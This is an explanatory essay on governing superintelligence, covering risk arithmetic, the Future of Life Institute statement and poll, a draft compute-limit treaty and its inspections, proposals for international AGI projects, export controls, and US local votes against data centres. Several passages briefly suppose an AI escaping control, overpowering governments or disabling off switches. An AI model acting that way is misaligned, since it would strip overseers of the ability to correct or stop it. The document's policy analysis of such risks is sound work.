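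Bostrom's calculation also gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for certain death for a randomly chosen 97% of people, if survivors gain the same long lives in both cases. Most people would find a plan to kill that 97% monstrous. A defender could say that deliberately killing people is worse than letting a risky technology go ahead. Yet risking everyone's life is worse in one respect, because it would probably leave nobody to have children or carry on anything that people value.

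Several readers argue that existing people care about humanity's future even if future people don't count. Bostrom answers that governments spend far more on the living than on distant generations. That shows that people discount the future, but they could still care about preventing extinction. Another reader fears outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using obedient AI to keep everyone else in servitude for centuries. The simple model leaves out such outcomes, and including them would lower the acceptable risk.

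Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites, finds that risks of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept higher risks. Builders who are old or ill could sincerely believe a launch is worthwhile when it is a bad bet for most people.

Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from speed, and thinks policy should perhaps give extra weight to people who are badly off. But their interests can conflict sharply with those of the young. Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise add 20 years to each person's life. Someone with 5 years left would have a 50% chance of living 25 more, an average of 12.5, which is 7.5 more than without it. Someone with 60 years left would have a 50% chance of living 80 more, an average of 40,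 which is 20 fewer than without it. A contractualist would side with the younger person, whose loss is larger than the other's gain. If superintelligence instead gave survivors 1,400 years, both would gain on average, and the younger person would need an objection that didn't rest on life expectancy.

The conflict would ease if people could live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. He calculates that if doctors could soon slow age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years for safer AI would be no worse for people than waiting less than 10 years is now. One reader complains that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although his case for speed depends on it. If research on ageing, perhaps helped by less powerful AI, has a good chance of success, the dying have a strong claim to more of it but a weaker claim to put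 everyone else at risk.

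## Should the most powerful AI be forbidden to everyone, or to all but a few?

Many people who want superintelligence banned propose a worldwide ban on only the most powerful systems. They would like to keep everything weaker, and AI far weaker than superintelligence might still produce treatments for ageing. Others expect somebody to build the most powerful systems whatever the law says, or want somebody to. They would allow only a few companies or governments to do the work, under rules meant to protect everyone else.

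### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories came from both ends of American politics. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Steve Bannon, once an adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

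Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Like drug regulation, it puts the burden of proof on the builder. But the Statement doesn't specify which scientists have to agree, or whether one country's public can give buy-in for the rest. If "broad consensus" came to mean near-unanimity, a few sincere doubters could keep the ban in place for decades.

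The Future of Life Institute also polled 2,000 American adults and reported the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Respondents read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, then said whether and when anyone should develop them. For superhuman AI, 64% said either never or not until it is proven safe and controllable, and 5% said as quickly as possible. For expert-level AI, 17% said never and another 40% wanted to wait for such proof.

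The 64% therefore includes people who would welcome superintelligence once it was safe. About 31% gave some other answer. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but he could reach that figure only by counting the 31% as opponents. The poll should be treated with some caution because a campaigning organisation ran it, though independent polls have also found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast.

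The ban would still allow almost all of today's AI. The Statement's preamble, quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". By that definition, an AI that beat every mathematician but couldn't run a company would be legal. The press release uses a lower threshold, "most cognitive tasks", which would also ban an AI that beat everyone at only 60% of tasks.

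Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek an international ban. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced similar legislation in the United States. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, campaigns for such laws. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks for something narrower, that governments limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors.

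### A draft treaty

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and a government that waited to see whether a company had built a superintelligence would act too late, so it needs to limit something it can measure beforehand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long associated with Yudkowsky and Soares. They offer their treaty as one way to put into practice the Statement, which tens of thousands of people had signed by late 2025.

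| Training run | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident. The upper threshold is also low: DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the threshold by mid-2025.

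People could keep using those older models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt work on products such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But new general-purpose models would have to use less training than models that anyone can already download. The treaty therefore forbids far more than the Statement does. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so the limit needs a wide safety margin.

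The limit would be worthless if countries could hide their chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it at a site open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips, though some small operators would have to move theirs into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits.

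Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the jobs an operator had declared to see whether the results matched. If they couldn't verify a site, its owner would have to switch it off.

A limit on training operations stops working if researchers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations. The number required for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be trained within the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. In about eight years, 16 chips could do the work that takes a data centre 100,000 chips now.

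For this reason the treaty would also ban research into better ways to train general-purpose models and into more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned work. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues say they aren't happy about restricting research but consider it unavoidable.

In the United States, this part would probably end up in court. American law already treats certain facts about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, discovers them, and the courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows that. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

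### What inspectors could check

Scher and colleagues assessed in 2025 how well inspectors could do each part of the job:

| Task | Could inspectors do it? |
|---|---|
| Find a data centre with 100,000 chips | Yes, from its size and power use |
| Find one with 10,000 chips | Probably |
| Find one with 1,000 chips | Unclear |
| Find a cluster of fewer than 100 chips | Quite difficult |
| Tell training from the ordinary running of a model | Yes, on site, for example by fitting slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster ones |
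| Check chips remotely | Not securely; suitable technology might take two to five years |
| Tell whether a running model is helping to design a better one | Unclear |
| Notice a few researchers trying a new method on ordinary computers | Difficult |

The treaty sets its limit at 16 chips, but inspectors might miss a cluster of 1,000. Those 1,000 chips could perform the banned number of operations in 12 days, but would need more than three years to perform 100 times as many. The best argument for setting the limit so low is that inspectors would have a good chance of catching anyone who went far beyond it, even though they couldn't enforce it exactly.

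The inspectors' job gets harder the longer a treaty is delayed. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models weren't obviously able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so the treaty could let people run them freely. AI has since taken on a growing share of AI research. A treaty signed now would need to control how people use the strongest models as well as how companies train new ones, and the methods for controlling use are the least developed.

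The treaty's voting rules are another weak point. A country could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but a council would have to agree unanimously. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its satellites, its spies, and whistleblowers, who are promised protection and asylum under the treaty.

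### How much surveillance would a ban need?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. Among billions of people, somebody would eventually use one. Bostrom argues that civilisation could survive such a discovery only if the police could stop almost anyone before they acted and the world could settle its most serious problems together. He describes an extreme version of such policing, in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, as a thought experiment and doesn't recommend introducing it now.

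How much surveillance a ban on AI would require depends on how much computing power it takes to build. As long as frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can monitor data centres and leave everyone else alone. If a home computer were enough, they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. Supporters of a ban can therefore argue that acting early would require much less surveillance than acting late.

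The ban on research would still mean watching people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in their workplaces. This would affect relatively few people, but it would burden them heavily, and an authoritarian government could easily misuse the records.

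Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This reply is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is a century away, or impossible, would see little justification for new surveillance powers.

### Countries that refuse

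Under the treaty, a country that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips from members. If it tried to build a superintelligence, members could move from sanctions and visa bans to sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips and, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. Members would also promise not to retaliate against each other for such attacks. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. All the targets were countries without nuclear weapons, and a threat to bomb data centres in nuclear-armed Russia would be much less believable and much more dangerous.

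A member could leave this treaty after 12 months' notice, but first it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build a superintelligence, so withdrawal would not really free it to build one.

The argument for forcing a ban on countries that never agreed to it is that their projects would put everyone else at risk without consent, and that a ban can at least be lifted later. This argument is much weaker for projects that come nowhere near superintelligence, many of which the treaty would also stop. A country could need approval from American and Chinese inspectors to build a better general-purpose model in its own language, even though the model would endanger nobody.

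The ban might be hard to lift. The treaty has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the ban might have to last for decades. Amending the treaty would require both the United States and China to agree, so either government could keep the ban in place indefinitely if it liked having no new rivals in AI.

### Would the superpowers sign?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the question of whether states would accept the monitoring that a ban needs, even if the monitoring worked. That depends partly on what each government thinks it would gain by building superintelligence alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the gain is an illusion. If superintelligence would give its first owner military dominance, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI that could defeat any army could also destroy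 its owner if it escaped control. Even an obedient one could give its controllers enough power to end democracy at home.

They conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it believed the other would too. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, building alone at 2, a race at 1 and being left behind at 0. If q is the probability that its rival holds back, then:

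- Holding back is worth 3q on average.
- Racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q.

The government does better by holding back if q is above one half, so inspections that make each side more confident in the other can prevent a race. But if the government values building alone at 4, racing is worth 1 + 3q, which is always more than the 3q it gets from holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so confidence in the rival no longer prevents a race. Only penalties for racing, or a change of mind about what victory would bring, could do so.

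Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first applies whether the most powerful AI is forbidden to everyone or to all but a few. Katzke and Futerman's argument is most persuasive to leaders who expect superintelligence to be enormously powerful. A leader who sees AI as an ordinary economic advantage has less reason to fear winning the race to build it, and less reason to accept foreign inspectors.

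One proposal would begin with a pact among middle powers, countries with real economic or military weight that can't match the United States or China in frontier AI. The pact would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economy and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would just about meet both thresholds. Members would stop selling AI-related hardware and software to countries outside the pact and stop buying AI services from them. The penalties would rise in steps agreed in advance, up to full economic isolation. In an extreme case, members could claim a right of self-defence.

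Such a pact could have real leverage if it included the right countries, such as the Netherlands, whose machines every maker of advanced chips depends on. It is meant to make each superpower eventually prefer joining to being the last one left outside. But a government that believed it was months from superintelligence might accept almost any temporary loss of trade, and middle powers could hardly go to war with it. The pact has the best chance if it starts while both superpowers still think superintelligence is some way off.

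### A few builders on behalf of everyone

A complete ban would also delay whatever good superintelligence might do. Some people therefore want to let a few builders continue under outside control. Fewer groups could then start a bad project by mistake, and the builders would face less pressure to cut corners.

The simplest method is to require a company to get a licence before training a model above a certain level. The company would also have to pass safety tests and protect the model's weights from theft. Inspectors could work on site, just as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at each American commercial nuclear plant. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, about 73% of respondents wanted AI regulated like medicines, with extensive testing before use.

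Scher and colleagues object that regulators don't know how to make superintelligence safe either. That is a reason to refuse licences today, but not to do without a licensing agency. An agency could impose a ban by refusing every application, then later lift it for one careful company at a time. The more serious problem is that one country's licences don't bind builders elsewhere.

A joint international project would deal with part of that problem. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes one modelled on Intelsat, which countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and later superintelligence. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada,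 Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would ban frontier training outside the project.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could win most decisions alone and no group of other countries could outvote it. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres, and, if the technology allowed, each country would hold part of an encrypted copy of the weights. The United States could then neither release a model by itself nor easily take one.

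Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of a 10% stake in the project. Half of that stake would be divided equally. If 180 countries qualified, each would own about 0.03% of the project, plus a share based on its population. Countries that refused would lose all trade connected with AI. For countries that want the benefits of superintelligence, this is a much better offer than the draft treaty's. It gives nothing to people who want nobody to build superintelligence, and Forethought accepts that the project would speed up AI development by paying for much larger training runs.

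Bostrom would rather use companies that already exist. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies build AGI and that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares. The host government, most likely the United States, would set safety rules but promise not to nationalise the company or force out foreign owners. The company could spread its data centres over several countries to make seizure harder. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" in his preface, and he doesn't hold the proposal with great conviction.

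Bostrom argues that open investment would spread ownership more widely than an American government project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. If Americans owned a project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For stock ownership worldwide, he estimates 0.90 to 0.92. Open investment would therefore be slightly less unequal, though the richest 1% already own almost half of the world's wealth.

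A company could easily share its profits with the world while a few people kept control, because some shares can carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000, so founders who held 1% of all the shares would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration, and wants votes as well as shares to be widely spread.

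Every plan that allows only a few builders raises the same worry, that its protections might work while the AI is being built but fail afterwards. Bostrom relies on property law, and on powerful shareholders who would resist a seizure because they would lose money. Forethought relies on shared off switches and divided weights. Courts and shareholders may be unable to enforce promises once somebody controls a system that can overpower governments. Off switches are more useful at that stage because they don't depend on anyone's goodwill, but only if neither the AI nor its controllers can disable them.

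### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is the best-known case of most countries agreeing to let a few keep a dangerous technology. It recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear powers. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

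Restraint on nuclear weapons has held up well. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb, and sanctions didn't make it stop. Inspectors now watch more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of over 1,400 cameras.

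The promised disarmament has gone worse. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But the United States and Russia still hold 90% of them, the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026, and some countries are adding warheads.

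Members meet about every five years to review the bargain. They last agreed on a final document in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026), and the May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without one. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and notes that a single regional issue also sank the previous two. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026*, still found divisions over all three parts of the bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Yet no wave of countries has left the treaty, because most have their own reasons not to want a bomb, whether or not the nuclear powers disarm.

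*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts this bargain to AI. Its name comes from "Atoms for Peace", a 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to help other countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Under O'Keefe's plan, the United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries, and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement, using their control over the supply of advanced chips.

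Countries that abstained from frontier AI would probably give up more than countries that abstain from nuclear weapons, because a frontier model might do much of a country's work, while a bomb earns no money. The plan also has no equivalent of the nuclear powers' promise to disarm, so the builders would keep their position for as long as they stayed ahead.

A promise of access is also easy to break. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* describes how the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, which forced the company to disable both. A country that had given up building AI in return for access would have had no remedy. Forethought's plan offers more protection because it includes ownership as well as access, though a small stake is little help if the majority owner switches off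 the service.

### Restraint without a bargain

Countries joined the nuclear treaty by signing it, but the US government limits access to AI chips without asking the countries it restrains. For years it has required licences to export advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could apparently rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

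A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Anyone supplying chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence if the data centre gives a company based in China, or in any of about 20 other places including Russia and Iran, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units on the government's scale, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence too, and countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their own trade.

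The rule doesn't limit American companies' training. It also allows much more than the draft treaty would. By the treaty's arithmetic, 750 H100s could complete a training run of the size the treaty would ban in about 16 days. The rule could slow Chinese developers and help the United States keep its lead, but it isn't designed to prevent superintelligence.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency behind it had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export regulations. The agency had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. It now says such rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, though National Law Review notes that it had never clearly said so.

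The great advantage of imposed restraint is speed. Washington issued the rule without negotiating with Beijing, and could do so again next year. But the countries it restrains have promised nothing and gain nothing by complying, so they have a strong reason to look for another way around it. China is already developing its own chip supply chain. Each chip it makes for itself weakens American control and would make a later treaty harder to verify.

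Export controls could still help bring about an agreement. The United States could offer to relax them if China accepted inspections and both countries limited their training, much as the draft treaty rewards members with the right to buy chips. Some records would be useful for enforcing both export controls and a treaty. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, information that treaty inspectors would also need.

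## How far can towns and states decide for themselves today?

The US federal government leaves most decisions about where data centres go to towns, counties and states. On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and 40 of the results favoured limits, according to National Law Review (2026). States also pass laws about how companies build AI models, and since 2025 the White House and some members of Congress have been trying to stop them.

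### What the towns voted for

Outlets disagree about the total number of measures. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) counts nearly 40, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counts 45, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* counts 47. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) counts at least 50, but that covers the whole year. The remaining differences seem to come mostly from how outlets define a single measure.

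Nearly half of the measures were in Ohio. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists 18 communities there, one of which, Wilmington, held separate referendums on four pieces of land. Counting those separately gives 21 measures, the Ohio total in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), and adding the votes to remove four local officials gives 25. Counting Wilmington's four referendums as one would also lower a national total that Common Dreams (2026) gave just before the election from 44 to 41.

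On every count, only one result went the industry's way. But some of the other votes had no legal force. At least seven, six of them in Illinois, only advised local officials. Capital B goes too far in writing that all the other places banned data centres or halted every planned one, because the measures varied a great deal:

| Kind of rule | Example | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on power | Trenton, Ohio: no data centre above 25 megawatts | 80% |
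| Complete ban | Hubbard, Ohio: no data centre of any size | 76% |
| Ban with an end date | Ottawa, Kansas: no large data centres for ten years | Majority |
| Pause | Eliot, Maine: no new data centres for a limited time | Majority |
| Vote on each project | Grove City, Ohio: voters must approve any development that covers 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day | 54.6% |
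| Conditions on subsidies | Perry, Ohio: a developer who wants tax breaks must post a bond to back its promises about jobs and tax revenue | 87% |

The 25-megawatt cap was the most common rule in the Midwest. That much power would supply about 20,000 American homes. The cap allows ordinary data centres but rules out the huge ones companies build for AI. According to National Law Review, critics say the limit has no clear technical basis and relies on outdated data about the size of large data centres.

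In Ohio, bans and caps won between 61% and 82% of the vote. Measures that only added a review or a public vote did worse, with 53% in Sprigg Township, 54.6% in Grove City and 60% in Monroe Township. These are different places, so the comparison is rough, but the review measures probably did worse because they also applied to other large developments, which gave more people a reason to vote no.

The industry's one win was over a measure of this kind in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where Applied Digital was already building a large data centre. About three-quarters of voters rejected a residents' group's proposal to require public hearings before the town approved big industrial projects. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against the proposal. A councilman feared that the company would ask to have its land removed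 from the town, which would then lose the taxes but still have the data centre next door.

### Monterey Park and Piqua

Monterey Park, a Los Angeles suburb of 60,000 people, was the first American city to ban data centres by public vote. An investment firm, HMC StratCap, wanted to build a data centre less than 500 feet from the nearest home. It would have used three times as much electricity as the rest of the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *voters in Monterey Park ban data centers* (2026). Hundreds of people came to a council meeting in January 2026 and spoke until after midnight. In March the council put a ban on the June ballot, and the firm, which had threatened to sue, withdrew its plan.

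Voters in Monterey Park, California, passed the ban, Measure NDC, by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The council had already stopped data centres, but a later council could have reversed that decision, whereas only another public vote can undo Measure NDC. Councilman Jose Sanchez also thought a public vote would strengthen the city's position in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Monterey Park Votes to Permanently Ban Data Centers* (2026) puts the tax revenue the city gave up at $5 million to $7 million a year, or roughly $80 to $120 per resident.

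Monterey Park voted after the developer had left. In Piqua, Ohio, the city commission approved a data centre for Meta in November 2025, and residents could not vote until a year later. They then banned data centres above 25 megawatts, with 67% in favour, and removed three commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, with at least 70% voting for each removal. WVXU expects most Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead, so Piqua's ban will probably stop future large data centres but may not stop Meta's.

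### Maine's veto and the December votes

Maine nearly imposed a statewide pause on new large data centres. In April 2026 its legislature passed a bill to halt permits until November 2027 for any that would draw 20 megawatts or more. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026).

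The veto left the choice with the towns. Jay could keep its project, at least 21 other municipalities had passed their own restrictions by November, and eight more towns then voted for limits. For effects that stay close to the building, such as noise, letting towns decide probably suited more people than a statewide rule would have. It did less for people whose town shares a power grid with another.

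On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre project by the developer Serverfarm. About 65% of the roughly 1,000 people who voted were in favour. Serverfarm also gets a 65% cut in property tax for 30 years. Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026) notes that the developer, not the city, has to repay the bonds. Supporters pointed to 200 permanent jobs. Debra Hobbs, who helped force the vote, thought Serverfarm had won people over partly by spending money in the town, including $150,000 for the local schools.

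By then Serverfarm had been building for months, so the vote was about the terms, not whether to have a data centre. Hobbs was disappointed mainly that the city hadn't renegotiated. The New Republic's *States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) lists one more vote this year, on 15 December in North Dakota.

### What limits a town's choice

Towns often refuse a data centre too late to stop it. Once a developer has a final permit, state law usually gives it a "vested right" to build the project despite later rule changes, and in some states a complete application is enough. Denver's council approved a one-year pause on new data centres in May 2026 because of a 600,000-square-foot data centre in the city, but the pause doesn't apply to that building, according to Denverite's *Data center moratorium gets unanimous approval in Denver* (2026). In nearby Aurora, Microsoft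 applied to build a data centre hours before a pause began in November.

Vested rights also mean that a ban can help the companies that arrived first. National Law Review tells industry readers that existing data centres now face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

Towns have only the powers their state gives them. In Lubbock, Texas, residents petitioned for an 18-month pause on data centers but accepted a 90-day one that the city could enforce under state law. Even the shorter pause requires two public hearings and about 90 days of preparation. One councilman who favoured a pause voted against starting it because he believed the city could impose one only once and should wait until after the next state legislative session (Texas Public Radio's *Lubbock takes first step toward data center moratorium* (2026)). Montana's right-to-compute law, which a company is using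 against Missoula's zoning rules, limits towns even more.

States can do much more than towns. The governor of Texas has taken two steps that no city in the state could have taken. In August he stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's power grid until an audit was finished, and in September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for them.

Courts are another obstacle to local choice, and voters can replace councillors more easily than they can cancel a contract those councillors approved. In March 2026 the council of Independence, Missouri, gave the company Nebius more than $6 billion in tax breaks for a data centre. Opponents tried to force a public vote, but the city refused and a judge sided with the city. In April voters removed two of the councillors who had approved the deal. The new mayor, Kevin King, had signed the petition for a vote but had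 come to support the data centre, and he promised only to hold Nebius to its contract, according to KBIA's *After these Independence councilmembers supported an AI data center, voters ousted them* (2026).

Some places avoid pauses on new data centres for fear of being sued. Sanford and Lee County in North Carolina warned of a "legal quagmire" and rewrote their data centre rules instead. Such rules can be hard to enforce. A commissioner in nearby Durham County pointed out that the county has no power over electricity use, so she didn't know how it could check that a data centre was keeping to its limit (WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026)).

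### Do refused projects go somewhere else?

No known systematic study has tracked what happens to refused projects, so the evidence is limited to a few stories. On the night Aurora approved its pause, the mayor announced that Vantage Data Centers had dropped a 500-megawatt project there. A resident quoted in OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026) understood that the company had decided to move, but the article names no new site. Aurora's pause also leaves undeveloped land in the east of the city open to data centres, so the council was directing them there as well as refusing them elsewhere.

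Other places are competing for the data centres their neighbours turn down. Near Monterey Park, four cities are offering faster permits and tax incentives. Two of them, City of Industry and Vernon, are mainly industrial and have around 300 permanent residents each. City of Industry borders 16 other communities, whose residents would breathe any pollution but have no vote there. Around Durham, three counties have paused large data centres, while several others and the city of Raleigh have not.

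When Lansing, Michigan, debated a six-month pause on data centers, some residents warned that developers would go to other cities. Ryan Kost, the councilman who drafted it, replied in WKAR's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026) that many nearby communities had done the same. That is a good reply as long as those communities keep their pauses. A developer needs land and power but rarely a particular town, so a project refused by one town will probably move to another, though it could be delayed if a hundred towns refuse.

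The refusals of November 2026 were too few to do much of that. Ohio has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, so even if each of the 18 Ohio communities had blocked a separate project, they would have stopped fewer than one in ten. A campaign group, Conserve Ohio, hopes to put a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot for a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, but developers could still go to the other 49 states.

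Whether a refusal has worked depends on why people wanted it. Most of the opponents interviewed in Ohio talked about electricity bills, noise and water. A refusal deals with noise and water, but not always with bills. It does much less for someone who objects to AI itself, because a land-use rule such as Measure NDC doesn't stop companies from training models elsewhere, or stop local employers, schools and hospitals from adopting them.

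Sarah Parady, a member of Denver's council, hopes that local refusals will have a wider effect. She said that if stopping huge data centres slowed the growth of AI, "that would be fine with me". If refusals do slow it, they also affect people elsewhere who want the benefits AI could bring.

### The fight over state AI laws

If a town's power ends at its boundary, a state might seem better placed to deal with the models themselves. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, and they made different choices:

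| State | In force | Notable duty on large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

None of these laws forbids anyone to train a model, but a state that wanted to go further could build on them. Congress could override them through preemption, the rule in American law that a valid federal statute defeats a state law that conflicts with it.

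The first big attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, a ten-year halt included in a 2025 budget bill, failed. Government Technology reports that 17 Republican governors asked Congress to take it out. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a compromise that would have cut the halt to five years and exempted some state laws, but Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because Inside Privacy reports that only Thom Tillis voted no, so Cruz must have voted to remove a provision he had been trying to save. SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts that supporters tried again later that year to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and failed.

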